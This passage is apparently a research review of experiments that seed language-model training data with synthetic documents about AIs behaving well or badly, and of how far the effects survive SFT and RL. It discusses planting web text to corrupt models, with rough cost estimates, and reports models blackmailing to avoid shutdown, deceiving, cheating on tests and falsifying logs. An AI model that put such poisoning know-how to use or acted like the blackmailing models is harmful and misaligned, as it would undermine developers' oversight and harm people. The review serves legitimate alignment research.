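Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, which followed Olmo 3's recipe but stopped before RL. The SFT data contained 2.15 million conversations, 5 to 7% of them about safety (the paper gives two different counts), and the models trained on the data twice. Post-training also reused the multiple-choice questions from midtraining, in chat form.

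The researchers emphasise that, after post-training, the positively seeded model chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. Both figures come from tests with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless. The base models were told only that they were an artificial intelligence, so calculating retention requires the post-trained results for the prompt "You are an AI assistant". The match is close but not perfect, because the wording differs slightly and the post-trained models received it as a system prompt. The table gives the percentage of bad choices.

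| Pretraining text | Main questions, before | Main questions, after | Held-out questions, before | Held-out questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7 | 41.0 | 39.6 | 38.8 |
| Filtered web text | 30.9 | 31.4 | 21.7 | 25.7 |
| Web text and negative documents | 50.8 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 19.1 |
| Web text and positive documents | 9.2 | 12.4 | 5.9 | 9.6 |

With the model trained on ordinary text as the control, retention for positive seeding was 81% on the main questions and 87% on the held-out ones. For filtering, which removes text, it was 70% and 73%. So most of the pretraining text's effect remained after SFT and preference training.

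But the control model itself hardly changed. Post-training lowered its rate by less than 4 points on the main questions and less than 1 on the others. Merely adding "helpful, honest, and harmless" to the prompt lowered it by about 7. This post-training did little to the disposition in question, so its failure to erase the differences between models doesn't tell us much about what a determined effort could do. (It even made the positively seeded model slightly worse.)

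Results with different prompts also provide some evidence that the control model made bad choices because it had learned from ordinary web text that AIs behave badly. Given only the instructions for answering, the post-trained control chose the bad option in 35% of the main questions and 29% of the held-out ones. Adding the sentence "You are an AI assistant" raised these rates to 41% and 39%, but made almost no difference to the model trained on filtered text. Random differences between training runs can't explain the control's increase, because the same model was tested with both prompts.

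The strangest result came from the negatively seeded model, whose rate fell from 51% to 27%, well below the control and also below the model trained on filtered text. It stayed below both on both sets of questions, under all four prompts the researchers tried. Its retention on the main questions works out at about −230%, but this figure is nearly meaningless because the initial gap was only 6 points.

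Tice and colleagues suggest an explanation based on work by Li and colleagues (2025), who found that exposure to toxic text early in training can make toxic behaviour easier to correct later. A model that has read many bad examples may form a clearer internal representation of what to avoid. One difficulty with this explanation is that the post-training safety data dealt mostly with misuse, so it would have had to correct behaviour it hardly covered.

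Another difficulty is that the decline began before post-training. The model's rate of bad choices fell substantially during the first 8.4 billion tokens of midtraining, even though the proportion of negative documents stayed the same. The researchers found no obvious mistake in their setup and have no explanation for the drop.

### Documents inserted late

To test whether timing matters, Tice and colleagues trained more models, adding the synthetic documents only late in training. Some models were trained on 500 million tokens of these documents during midtraining, and others on the same amount after midtraining, mixed half and half with ordinary midtraining text. Both kinds started from the control model's pretrained weights, which makes the comparison cleaner than one between models pretrained separately. The rates in the table are again percentages of bad choices on the main questions,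 with the prompts matched as before. The retention figures are calculated from these rates and the corresponding held-out results.

| Documents and when the model read them | Before post-training | After | Retention | Retention, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, throughout | 9.2 | 12.4 | 81% | 87% |
| Positive, midtraining only | 6.0 | 20.2 | 54% | 54% |
| Positive, after midtraining | 0.9 | 14.4 | 61% | 65% |
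| Negative, throughout | 50.8 | 26.8 | ended below control | no initial gap |
| Negative, midtraining only | 67.2 | 46.8 | 26% | 12% |
| Negative, after midtraining | 73.5 | 47.5 | 23% | 13% |

Before post-training, later documents had a larger effect in both directions, although the models were trained on less than a tenth as many. The negative documents now pushed the rate far above 50%, so these models clearly preferred the bad option, including on the held-out questions. Later documents probably have more effect because less training follows them.

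Post-training then removed a larger share of what the late documents had added. Positive documents spread throughout training had the highest retention and the lowest final rate. Their advantage is even larger on the log-odds scale, where retention was 77%, compared with 40% for documents added only during midtraining and 32% for those added after it. This supports the idea that material learned early lasts longer, although the models seeded throughout were also trained on eleven times as many documents.

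Late negative seeding had a modest lasting effect. With the matched prompt, the two models ended 6 or 7 points above the control on the main questions. The gap was about 10 points when the prompt contained only instructions, and about 9 when the model was prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. On the held-out questions, the gap ranged from under 3 points to nearly 10, depending on the prompt, and the low end of that range is within the margin of error. A developer that trained on such documents just before post-training would therefore get a somewhat worse assistant from this recipe, even if it instructed the assistant to behave well.

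Retention looks different when the negatively and positively seeded models are compared with each other, which is possible for the two sets of documents about Claude. Both models in a pair were trained on documents about the same situations at the same stage, so the comparison isolates the effect of how the AI behaved in them. When the documents were spread throughout training, post-training reduced the gap between the models from 42 points to 14, a retention of 35%. Retention was 43% when the documents appeared only in midtraining and 46% when they came after it. By this measure, post-training removed more than half of the gap in every case, and early seeding lasted no better than late seeding.

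The early pair has the lowest retention because the negatively seeded model declined steeply. The documents' content alone can't explain that decline, since documents of the same kind had the opposite effect when they came late. Either early exposure makes bad behaviour easier to correct, or that training run was unusual.

Someone who plants text on the web has little control over which stage of training uses it. Most of it will end up in the pretraining corpus, where negative documents did no lasting harm in this experiment. The planted text could have the effect seen later in training only if the developer selected it for midtraining.

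The amount of text is an obstacle too. One per cent of Olmo 3's pretraining mix would be about 59 billion tokens, or some 80 million documents of the average length Tice and colleagues used. They paid about $500 per billion tokens for part of their synthetic text, so generating that much might cost only $30,000. Getting it crawled and past the filters for duplicates and quality would be much harder. But one per cent may not be necessary. Most models reached their final rates early in midtraining, which suggests that far fewer documents might have been enough.

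### How far the claim of persistence holds

Tice and colleagues say that the effects of pretraining persist through post-training. They trained only one model per condition, but random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the result for positive documents. They added these documents to both unfiltered and filtered text at the same three stages, and all six models ended between 11% and 20% with the matched prompt, compared with 41% and 31% for the controls. With filtered text, retention was 78% for documents throughout training, 49% for midtraining only and 60% for documents after midtraining, very close to the figures for unfiltered text.

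The decline of the negatively seeded model rests on a single run. Other results suggest how much single runs can vary. On a test of easy science questions, the model trained on positive documents throughout scored 74%, while the model trained on the same documents along with filtered text scored 84%, close to the control's 85%. The 74% score may therefore not be an effect of the seeding. The paper's error bars reflect only differences between versions of the prompt, so they don't cover variation between runs.

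What exactly persisted is less clear. Tice and colleagues accept that the documents may have worked mainly because they describe AIs in the same situations as the main questions. The held-out questions only partly address this concern. They came from a different book, but the same model wrote them in the same two-choice format about the same sorts of risk.

Less similar text had much less effect. One experiment used public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI character, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which the hero has a loyal AI companion. Even before post-training, models midtrained on these novels did far worse on the questions than models midtrained on the targeted documents. This may be because most of a novel isn't about how the AI behaves, or because models of this size can't generalise from such stories to a decision about shutting down a data centre. The result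 makes it less likely that ordinary fiction, whether its AIs are good or bad, has effects as large as those of the synthetic documents.

The results on persistence also differed in a broader test. Tice and colleagues asked the models thousands of multiple-choice questions about personality, such as how to respond to a user who wants to destroy a competitor's business in revenge. Before post-training, the model seeded with positive documents scored lower on manipulativeness and psychopathy than the models trained on ordinary text or negative documents. Post-training removed most of these differences. The AI Futures Project would predict this result, but it would also be expected if post-training overrides the traits that its examples bear on. Conversations about dangerous requests and toxic language are closely related to whether to help someone take revenge, but have very little bearing on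 whether an AI should deceive its developers about its successor.

Safety data aimed at deception and power-seeking might therefore have closed much of the gap on the main questions. Tice and colleagues didn't try this, and they point out that the field lacks open datasets of this kind. They borrowed their recipe from Olmo 3, and the published Olmo 3 model of similar size chose the bad option 14% of the time with the matched prompt, almost as rarely as their positively seeded model. A model can therefore reach a low rate on these questions without this particular seeding. But Olmo 3 had much more pretraining and also went through RL, so we can't tell from this comparison which stage made the difference.

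When someone plants text in pretraining data, post-training could normally lack safety data relevant to it. The high retention of positive seeding is good evidence about that case, but poor evidence about what happens once a developer has noticed a problem and trained against it.

The questions also measure which option a small model picks in a single turn, which may differ from what an assistant would do over a long task. The answers do reflect real changes in character, since models that the researchers fine-tuned on harmful advice gave far more bad answers. The experiment didn't include RL, but adding it wouldn't necessarily have reduced retention. In the experiment with documents about Claude, RL left more of the seeded behaviour than SFT did. But that RL trained good conduct in conversation, and RL on maths, code and other tasks with checkable answers may have a different effect. OpenAI's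 *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) lists the latter among the main gaps in the evidence, along with larger models and realistic tasks in which an AI acts on its own.

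## Whether the effects survive reasoning training and larger models

Commercial assistants are larger than Tice and colleagues' models, are trained for weeks with RL on maths and code, and carry out long tasks on their own. In 2026 three teams tested the effects of seeded documents under conditions closer to these. OpenAI's team found little effect outside questions like those in the documents, while Anthropic's found improvements that lasted through RL. The third team released its models, and other researchers have retested them with mixed results.

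### Seeding before training on maths and code

OpenAI's researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' positive documents (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number of negative ones. They did not train a third copy on either set. One of the positive documents outlines a story in which an AI that monitors a data centre chooses honesty over deception. A negative one, written as a news feature, describes a similar AI that notices a security flaw in another system's code and keeps quiet about it. The researchers mixed in no other text, so these documents were far more concentrated than they would be in a web crawl.

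All three copies then went through SFT and RL on maths, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training, so any change in the seeded dispositions would be a side effect of learning to solve problems. Afterwards, the three models did about equally well on graduate-level science questions and competitive programming, so ability can't explain any difference in their behaviour.

On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the positively seeded model scored best and the negatively seeded one worst, as expected. The gaps between models were smaller than in the original experiment, and all three chose the good option much more often. The gaps narrowed further on the textbook questions, which are a little further from the documents. During RL, the scores of the positively seeded and unseeded models held steady or fell slightly, while the negatively seeded model's score rose and then fell. The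 researchers write in their introduction that the harm from negative documents tends to disappear with reasoning training, which is hard to reconcile with the clear ordering they describe later.

The order did not hold in seven tests based on chat. In one, the researchers had each model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations that tend to provoke deception, then checked its reasoning for deception with a separate model. Other tests covered sabotage of human oversight and compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models. On five of the seven, the positively and negatively seeded models scored about the same. The positively seeded model did better in a scenario where a model facing replacement can blackmail someone to prevent it. The negatively seeded model did better on questions about difficult trade-offs in fields such as health and law, which measure concern for people's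 long-term wellbeing.

Both seeded models also did at least as well as the unseeded one on every chat test, and much better on the blackmail and wellbeing tests. OpenAI's researchers suggest that training on documents about AI conduct of either kind makes the subject more salient to a model. If so, comparing a model trained on positive documents with one trained on no documents about the subject overstates how much the good examples themselves contributed.

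The last tests had the models act as agents. Some measured whether a model would secretly break rules or underperform on purpose. Others used coding problems that can't be solved honestly, so any model that passed must have cheated. The positively seeded model did best at avoiding collusion with another agent and at not falsifying logs, but worst on a task that involved verifying a long document. Averaged over all the agent tests, the three models didn't differ significantly.

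The researchers have no good explanation for the cases where negative documents led to better behaviour. They mention Tice and colleagues' suggestion about their own negatively seeded model, that exposure to bad conduct makes good conduct easier to learn later. But in this experiment, the later training included nothing meant to teach good conduct. Scores on every chat test except blackmail still improved during RL, and on questions other than the original ones, more RL made a bigger difference than the choice of documents.

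This gives some support to the AI Futures Project's view that post-training outweighs what came before. But the chat and agent tests require a model that can already hold a conversation and use tools, so there is no gap from before post-training to compare with, and no way to calculate how much of the effect survived. RL may have overridden a general tendency to misbehave, or the documents may have taught the models only how to answer questions about AIs in dilemmas, leaving nothing to override on the other tests.

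Someone trying to corrupt a model could train it on 340 million undiluted tokens of AIs misbehaving, do nothing to correct it afterwards, and still get a model that behaves no worse on average in the more realistic tests. This is stronger evidence against a lasting effect from general stories about bad AIs than Tice and colleagues' experiment, because their post-training included safety data.

OpenAI's researchers call the results preliminary. They trained one model per condition, used only one family of documents, and acknowledge that 340 million tokens may have been too few. They also think documents seen earlier, during pretraining, might produce dispositions that better survive RL.

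### Documents about Claude's constitution

Anthropic instead started with a model that already misbehaved. In its best-known test, a model has a goal, such as serving American interests, and access to a company's email. It reads emails showing that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people in up to 96% of trials of such scenarios, according to *Teaching Claude why*.

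In *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer account of the same research, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the misconduct to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat without tools. They argue that when the model acted alone in a dramatic office scenario, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in such stories. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. When the company ran a small version of its safety-focused post-training, the rate of misconduct fell slightly and then levelled off.

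If they are right, ordinary web text gave the model a disposition that survived a full commercial training pipeline, which is what Turner worried about. The evidence is indirect, because nobody has trained a version of Claude without the stories. The effect of the name shows that safety training attached good conduct partly to the character called Claude, but it doesn't show where the bad conduct came from.

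Kutasov and colleagues generated documents based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave, to change what the model expects of AIs. Claude listed about a hundred types of document and divided these into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. It then wrote several documents for each subtype, and a fresh instance of Claude revised every draft. Some documents criticise the constitution, as real commentary would. The researchers also generated fictional stories about AIs that behave well, including some 12,000 in which the narration shows an AI setting healthy boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. None of the stories were written specifically about blackmail.

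The researchers trained a base model on this material and then on a small amount of general chat data. With the best mixture of documents and stories, the blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% for a model trained without the documents. The rate kept falling as the corpus grew to 350 million tokens. Adding the 12,000 stories to other documents reduced the rates of blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

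To test whether the improvement would last, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller model. One had only general SFT, mostly on harmless tasks such as maths and coding. The other three were first trained on the constitutional documents, and then on either the same general SFT data, examples of harmless behaviour, or answers to questions about the model's values. All four then went through RL in environments that reward harmlessness. Anthropic reports that the versions that behaved better before RL kept their lead throughout, both in avoiding misconduct and in actively behaving admirably.

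That is good news for a developer who wants to use such documents, because safety RL didn't make them redundant. It is weaker evidence that pretraining dispositions resist overriding, because the RL rewarded the same kind of conduct the documents encouraged. The researchers chose these environments as the most likely to reduce misconduct. They did not test whether the lead would survive long RL on unrelated tasks, and they don't claim that the documents would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. A gap that shrinks from 40 points to 5 is also still a lead, so keeping a lead is a looser standard than high retention.

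The comparison also lacked a model trained on unrelated text, since the baseline had no document training at all, and a model trained on documents about AIs behaving badly. OpenAI's negative documents also reduced blackmail, so part of Anthropic's improvement may have come from the subject of AI ethics alone. Probably not all of it did, because OpenAI's positive documents reduced blackmail more than the negative ones did.

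The same research also includes an override that needed little data. Averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the assistant resists temptations very similar to those in the tests, but this only lowered the rate to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to 3%. The best dataset lowered it to about 1% with 3 million tokens of conversation in which a user, rather than the assistant, faces a dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice.

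So if the tendency to blackmail came from pretraining, post-training could almost eliminate it in these tests with about a hundredth as much text as the largest set of constitutional documents. A large amount of ordinary safety training had not done so. The quality of the examples mattered a lot. The rate was 19% instead of 1% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution better.

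They also warn that a low score can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on invented temptations like those in the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations unlike its training examples, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

### Blackmail in a 120-billion-parameter model

Cho and colleagues (2026) tested constitutional documents on a much larger public model, Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron Super. They midtrained one version on equal parts constitutional documents and ordinary pretraining text, and a control on the same kind of ordinary text alone. The constitutional documents in the version discussed here include worked reasoning. Both models then went through the same SFT and RL. Matching the control in these ways avoids one weakness of Anthropic's design.

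In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) retested the released models on the blackmail scenario, with 400 samples per model. The table combines their results with the rates Cho and colleagues reported for the models before SFT. The gaps and retention figures are calculated from these rates.

| Stage | Control | Seeded with constitutional documents | Gap | Retention |
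|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 19% | 0% | 19 points | |
| After SFT | 37% | 31.5% | 5.5 points | 29% |
| After RL | 45% | 32.5% | 12.5 points | 66% |

The gap after SFT could be due entirely to chance. With 400 samples per model, its standard error is about 3.4 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to 12 points. The gap after RL is much less likely to be due to chance, with an interval of about 6 to 19 points. If we treat the initial 19-point gap as exact, these intervals correspond to retaining between zero and 64% of it after SFT, and between 31% and 100% after RL.

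RL seems to have restored part of what SFT had removed, but we can't conclude that from the data either. The two gaps differ by 7 points, with a standard error of almost 5 that doesn't include variation between training runs.

The first row is the least certain part of the comparison. It comes from different authors, who may have used different prompts or grading, and it describes models that had not yet learned to act as assistants. Some of them may have failed to blackmail anyone because they couldn't follow the scenario. That could partly explain why the control's rate nearly doubled during SFT and rose again during RL. Both models blackmailed more often as training went on, so the 19-point gap may be a poor measure of how strong the seeded disposition was initially.

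Nutter and colleagues conclude that post-training undid much of the improvement. The seeded model never blackmailed anyone before post-training, but did so about a third of the time afterward. The documents still seem to have an effect, since the seeded model's blackmail rate after RL is more than a quarter below the control's. The problem also seems to be later training rather than the documents themselves, because when Nutter and colleagues added the weight changes from midtraining to models that had already been post-trained, the blackmail rate was about 1% or lower.

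The seeded model's advantage was steadier on Tice and colleagues' questions. It chose the good option 98.0% of the time after SFT, compared with 94.6% for the control, and the gap was slightly larger after RL (98.1% vs. 94.1%). On a test of whether models maintain good conduct under pressure, the seeded model did slightly worse than the control after both SFT (86.2% vs. 90.0%) and RL (86.9% vs. 88.8%). It did no better on conflicts between values. It lied less often on an honesty test, but 75 questions were too few to establish a real difference between the models.

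As in OpenAI's results, the advantage is consistent on two-option questions, and results elsewhere are mixed. But Cho and colleagues had not trained their models on documents about the situations in those questions, as OpenAI had for many of them, so close similarity to the documents can't be the only reason the questions keep showing an effect. A modest change in attitude may simply show up easily when a model chooses between a stated good option and a stated bad one.

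### What could reconcile the results

The three experiments conflict less than their headlines suggest. All three used a version of the blackmail scenario, and in each, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs did better than the model that wasn't. Their results differ more on whether the benefit extends to other behavior and how much of it lasts when post-training has other aims.

Differences in what post-training rewarded may well explain the second disagreement. Anthropic's RL rewarded harmlessness, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to problems. Testing this explanation would require putting copies of one seeded model through both kinds of RL, which none of the three teams did. Hu and colleagues' earlier experiment comes closest. In it, RL that rewarded only formatting left a seeded tendency to cheat in place, while RL for good conduct removed most of it. Training on conduct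 might therefore preserve good seeding and override bad seeding. Training on maths may also affect seeded behaviour, since it evidently changed conduct in OpenAI's models.

The training method can matter too, even when the task stays the same. In one trading-ship experiment, Baines and colleagues trained models on tasks where following the rules and maximising profit led to the same choice. After SFT on these tasks, a model that had read about the rules followed them 34 points more often than the control when the rules and profit conflicted. After RL without written reasoning, the difference was 8 points. After RL with written reasoning, the model often considered the rules, and sometimes quoted them word for word, before taking the profitable option.

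Another possible explanation is the type of document used. Tice and colleagues' documents describe an AI making a choice. Anthropic's documents explain a whole set of values, often at length, and its stories include the character's reasons. Kutasov and colleagues compared several types and found that imitations of ordinary web text, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, worked best. Turning the same material into questions and answers made it less effective at teaching what the constitution says. Baines and colleagues found that documents generally worked less well when they described a rule instead of giving examples of an AI following it.

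Nobody has yet compared Tice and colleagues' documents with Anthropic's in the same model with the same post-training. The type of document may not be the whole explanation. The documents used to seed the 120-billion-parameter model also dealt with a constitution and included reasoning, yet the seeded model's blackmail rate rose from zero to almost a third during SFT.

Differences in the amount of text explain even less. OpenAI used 340 million tokens, Anthropic used between 14 million and 350 million, and Cho and colleagues used about half of a one-billion-token mixture. More text did help in Anthropic's experiments, so OpenAI's model might have needed more, but a shortage of text can't be the general reason why one team found lasting benefits and another didn't. Baines and colleagues varied the amount of midtraining text from a million tokens to a billion and found that even large changes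 mattered less than the content of a small fine-tuning set.

All three teams inserted their documents between pretraining and post-training, so the stage of insertion can't explain why their results differ from each other. It might explain why they differ from the results of Tice and colleagues, whose positive documents lasted best when they were spread throughout training. That comparison has been made only in small models without RL. Nutter and colleagues tested a different change of timing in a 14-billion-parameter model, using documents about an AI that cares about animal welfare. When the model was trained on them before SFT on about 200,000 examples, it scored 46 out of 100 for this concern, compared with 29 for a control. When it was trained on them after SFT, it scored 66. But late insertion also badly damaged the model, cutting its score on school maths problems from 82% to 3%, so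 the higher score doesn't simply reflect a stronger concern for animal welfare.

OpenAI's researchers favour the explanation that their results depend on how closely the tests match the documents, and the shrinking gaps fit this well. But their tests changed format as well as subject, from two-option questions to chats to agent tasks, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Anthropic's stories count against a strict version of this explanation, because they reduced blackmail without being about blackmail. Two-option questions about subjects the documents don't cover, and agent tasks about situations they do cover, could separate the effects of format and subject, but neither team reports trying them.

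The documents may also make models better at recognising tests. Tice and colleagues' documents are full of the vocabulary of AI safety research, and a model trained on thousands of them may recognise an email about an affair as a planted temptation. It would then behave better in the test but not in real use. This could explain why positive and negative documents both reduced blackmail in OpenAI's models, a possibility the researchers raise but did not measure. Kutasov and colleagues used models pretrained before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models could not have memorised that test, but they might still have recognised the situation as contrived. In Nutter and colleagues' retest, the seeded model behaved almost equally well whether the scenario described it as monitored or unmonitored. That is mildly reassuring, though a model that recognised the test might not have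 treated the description as true.

The effect of size is hard to isolate because each team changed the documents and the post-training along with the model. Baines and colleagues kept the method the same across models from 12 billion to about 110 billion parameters and found that a little contrary fine-tuning could outweigh the seeding at every size. A 4-billion-parameter model didn't respond to the documents at all, at doses up to 50 million tokens. This suggests that tests on very small models may understate the initial effect of seeding, but it doesn't show whether the effect lasts longer as models get larger. Anthropic has used its methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and reports better behaviour, but it changed other parts of its safety training at the same time. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about scale.

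## How little fine-tuning it takes to change a motivation or persona

Seeded text has the most influence when later training leaves a model's motive open. Suppose fine-tuning teaches an assistant to recommend cream cheese. The examples fit equally well whether its reason is that cream cheese is cheap or that it is American. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Chloe Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of case. One set of midtraining documents ties the taste for cream cheese to affordability, and another ties it to America. The models then get the same fine-tuning on cream cheese, and the experiment measures how strongly they favour affordability or America afterwards. Baines and colleagues later reproduced the experiment as closely as the published material allowed.

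A pro-American model is not enough to show that the documents changed what it learned from the cheese examples, since documents about America might have that effect on their own. Baines and colleagues therefore compared the documents' effect with and without the fine-tuning:

$$\text{interaction} = (T_{\text{docs, cheese}} - T_{\text{cheese}}) - (T_{\text{docs}} - T_{\text{neither}})$$

*T* measures how strongly the model expresses the value being tested. A positive result means that the documents had a larger effect with the cheese examples than alone. Across six models and two values, six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama had the largest effect for America and none for affordability, while Mistral-Nemo had the reverse. So documents can determine which motive a model learns from ambiguous examples, but not reliably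 at this scale.

The same idea can limit the damage from bad training data. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) midtrained the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron Super on 300 million tokens of documents about AIs that may misbehave in a special quarantine mode, marked by an invented word, but behave normally outside it. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice, using a prompt that put it in this mode. The advice could therefore come from either a malicious assistant or a decent one in an unusual mode. When tested outside the mode, the model misbehaved 17% of the time on a broad set of tests, compared with 41% for a model that had the same fine-tuning and prompt but was not midtrained on the documents.

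Much of this improvement didn't require documents about unsafe behaviour. Documents about harmless quarantine modes, such as one in which the AI relates every question to baking, cut misbehaviour by 13 points on average, compared with 20 for documents about unsafe behaviour.

### One assignment, two rules

In their trading-ship experiment, Baines and colleagues had AI clerks assign crews to voyages. In the charter documents, the clerks follow rules that never mention cost. A crew qualifies if its skill is at least equal to the voyage's difficulty, it has completed fewer than three voyages that week, and it has any specialty the voyage requires. Of the crews that qualify, the one with the fewest voyages that year gets the job, and further rules break ties. In the profit documents, the clerks choose the cheapest crew, because the payment for each voyage is fixed.

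One of the paper's examples is a five-day voyage for three sailors that pays 700 coins, has a difficulty of 4 and requires skill in tide timing. All five crews have that specialty and are under the weekly limit.

| Crew | Skill | Total price in coins |
|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 405 |
| Uvara | 2 | 510 |
| Ilyan | 3 | 795 |
| Jorra | 2 | 815 |
| Aldren | 3 | 890 |

Kest is the only crew with enough skill and is also the cheapest, so a clerk who picks Kest could be following either rule. The researchers create conflicts between the rules by changing the prices. If Kest's fixed fee rose from 40 to 240 coins, its total would be 605. The charter would still require Kest, but a clerk maximising profit would send Uvara and keep 190 coins instead of the 95 left after paying Kest.

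The largest model in the experiment was GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters. The researchers midtrained separate copies on the charter documents, the profit documents or unrelated text, then gave each copy the same general instruction training. Finally, they trained each copy on 8,192 examples of crew assignments, most of which gave only the name of the chosen crew, without an explanation. In one version of this training set, all the examples were ambiguous. In others, the researchers replaced 164 of them (2%) with cases where the rules conflict and the answer follows one rule.

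They then tested the models on 3,000 assignments where the two rules conflict. Each cell below gives the percentage of charter choices, then of profit choices. In the remaining cases, the model chose another crew or gave an unreadable answer.

| Fine-tuning examples | Charter documents | Unrelated text | Profit documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ambiguous | 90 / 7 | 37 / 55 | 5 / 92 |
| 164 favour profit | 13 / 82 | 5 / 92 | 0 / 62 |
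| 164 favour the charter | 92 / 5 | 77 / 9 | 38 / 46 |
| All favour the charter | 98 / 0 | 98 / 0 | 92 / 1 |

With ambiguous examples, the documents almost completely determined the model's choices. But 164 examples that favoured profit cut charter choices from 90% to 13%, after midtraining on 190 million tokens of charter documents. (These were about 47.5 million different tokens, shown four times.)

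The paper gives three sizes for the conflicting data: 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens. According to its appendix, each example has between 300 and 1,200 tokens, so the 164 examples would contain between 49,000 and 197,000, which rules out 45,000. The other two figures are both possible, and might describe the same data if one counts a single pass and the other counts both training passes. The model learned only from the answers, about 2% of the text, so at most about 4,000 tokens per pass changed its behaviour.

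### What survived the 164 examples

The fall from 90% to 13% overstates how much of the seeding's effect disappeared, because the same examples also pushed the control model towards profit. The gap between the two models shrank from 53 percentage points to 8, so about 15% of it remained, or 38% if measured in log-odds. The seeded model still followed the charter more than twice as often as the control.

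The 164 examples also made the model sensitive to price. It followed the charter much less often as the extra cost of the charter's crew rose, whereas after ambiguous fine-tuning it had followed the charter about equally often regardless of the extra cost. The examples seem to have weakened the model's preference for following the charter rather than erased it.

In the reverse experiment, by contrast, examples that favoured the charter cut the profit-seeded model's profit choices from 92% to 46%. Profit still led by 46% to 38% in the full results, although Baines and colleagues describe the change as a reversal. The same examples cut the control's profit choices from 55% to 9%, so the seeding's effect, measured as the gap between the two models, stayed at 37 points.

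This was the only case with significant resistance. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the corresponding gap shrank from 37 points to 6. The researchers trained only one model per condition, so the resistance in GLM could be a property of larger models or the result of an unusual run.

These figures also allow a rough check of the literal persona selection model, in which fine-tuning only reweights characters. If that were all it did, the 164 examples would change the odds by the same factor in the seeded and control models. In GLM, the profit examples divided the control model's odds of choosing charter over profit by about 12 and the charter-seeded model's odds by about 81. The seeded motive therefore weakened more than the literal persona selection model predicts. With a factor of 12, the seeded model would have ended up choosing the two about equally often. The check is rough because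 a model's choices across many assignments need not match the weight it gives to a character.

### More documents, and rules without examples

More documents strengthened the seeded motive when the fine-tuning was ambiguous, but did little to protect it from conflicting examples. The table gives the percentage of charter choices at different doses.

| Model | Tokens of charter documents | All examples ambiguous | 164 favour profit |
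|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 1 million | 18 | 7 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 50 million | 65 | 9 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 5 million | 48 | 5 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 190 million | 75 | 5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 190 million | 90 | 13 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1 billion | 89 | 17 |

Using five times as much midtraining text made GLM choose the charter only 4 points more often after fine-tuning on the conflicting examples. Most of the effect of midtraining also disappeared when the fine-tuning examples were balanced, with a tenth favouring the charter, a tenth favouring profit and the rest ambiguous.

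Baines and colleagues tested whether seeding a whole set of principles covers situations that no fine-tuning example does. They fine-tuned models entirely on examples that followed the charter, but left out cases that depended on two of its seven rules for choosing a crew, the weekly limit and one of the tie-breaks. On the five demonstrated rules, models without charter documents did as well as models seeded with them. On the two omitted rules, GLM made the right choice 53% of the time with charter documents and 19% without them. For the larger Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%.

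Even this partial success depended on worked examples in the documents. About half the charter documents show a clerk applying the rules to a particular case, while the others only describe the practice. When the researchers midtrained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma on this mix and fine-tuned it on ambiguous cases, it followed the charter 65% of the time, compared with 22% for the control. With descriptions alone, the rate was 37%. Published essays on how AIs ought to behave should therefore have less effect than the same amount of text with specific cases.

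A second invented subject was a programming language called Python 4. The documents described eight unusual features, such as ending every line with two semicolons. The fine-tuning examples used only four of them. The other four included writing AND in capitals and writing a thousand as 1_000. The largest model used the four features missing from the examples in 75% of tests before fine-tuning, 68% after 256 examples and 50% after 1,024. In the smallest model, the rate fell from 48% to 9%.

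None of these examples included a statement that the missing features were wrong. The model may have learned from them what Python 4 code normally looks like, and stopped using whatever they left out. If so, ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of task can weaken a seeded habit that nobody knows about, or one that the developer wants to keep.

The charter documents also had less effect when RL replaced SFT. Their reported advantage fell from 34 points to 8, though this drop may be overstated, because the paper's full table suggests an advantage of only about 20 points after SFT. Both rules earned full reward on the ambiguous assignments, so RL could strengthen whichever one the model already used more. Before RL, the charter-seeded model chose profit slightly more often than the charter's rule, 32% to 26%, which may explain why it ended up preferring profit.

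### Small datasets that change a persona

Training on the 164 profit examples changed how the model assigned crews, but apparently not much else. Baines and colleagues tested both charter-seeded versions of GLM on the charter's rules and gave them everyday dilemmas, such as whether to order from a cheaper supplier or from one that is owed the order under a fairness policy. The version trained on the profit examples knew the charter as well as the other version did and favoured following rules about as often.

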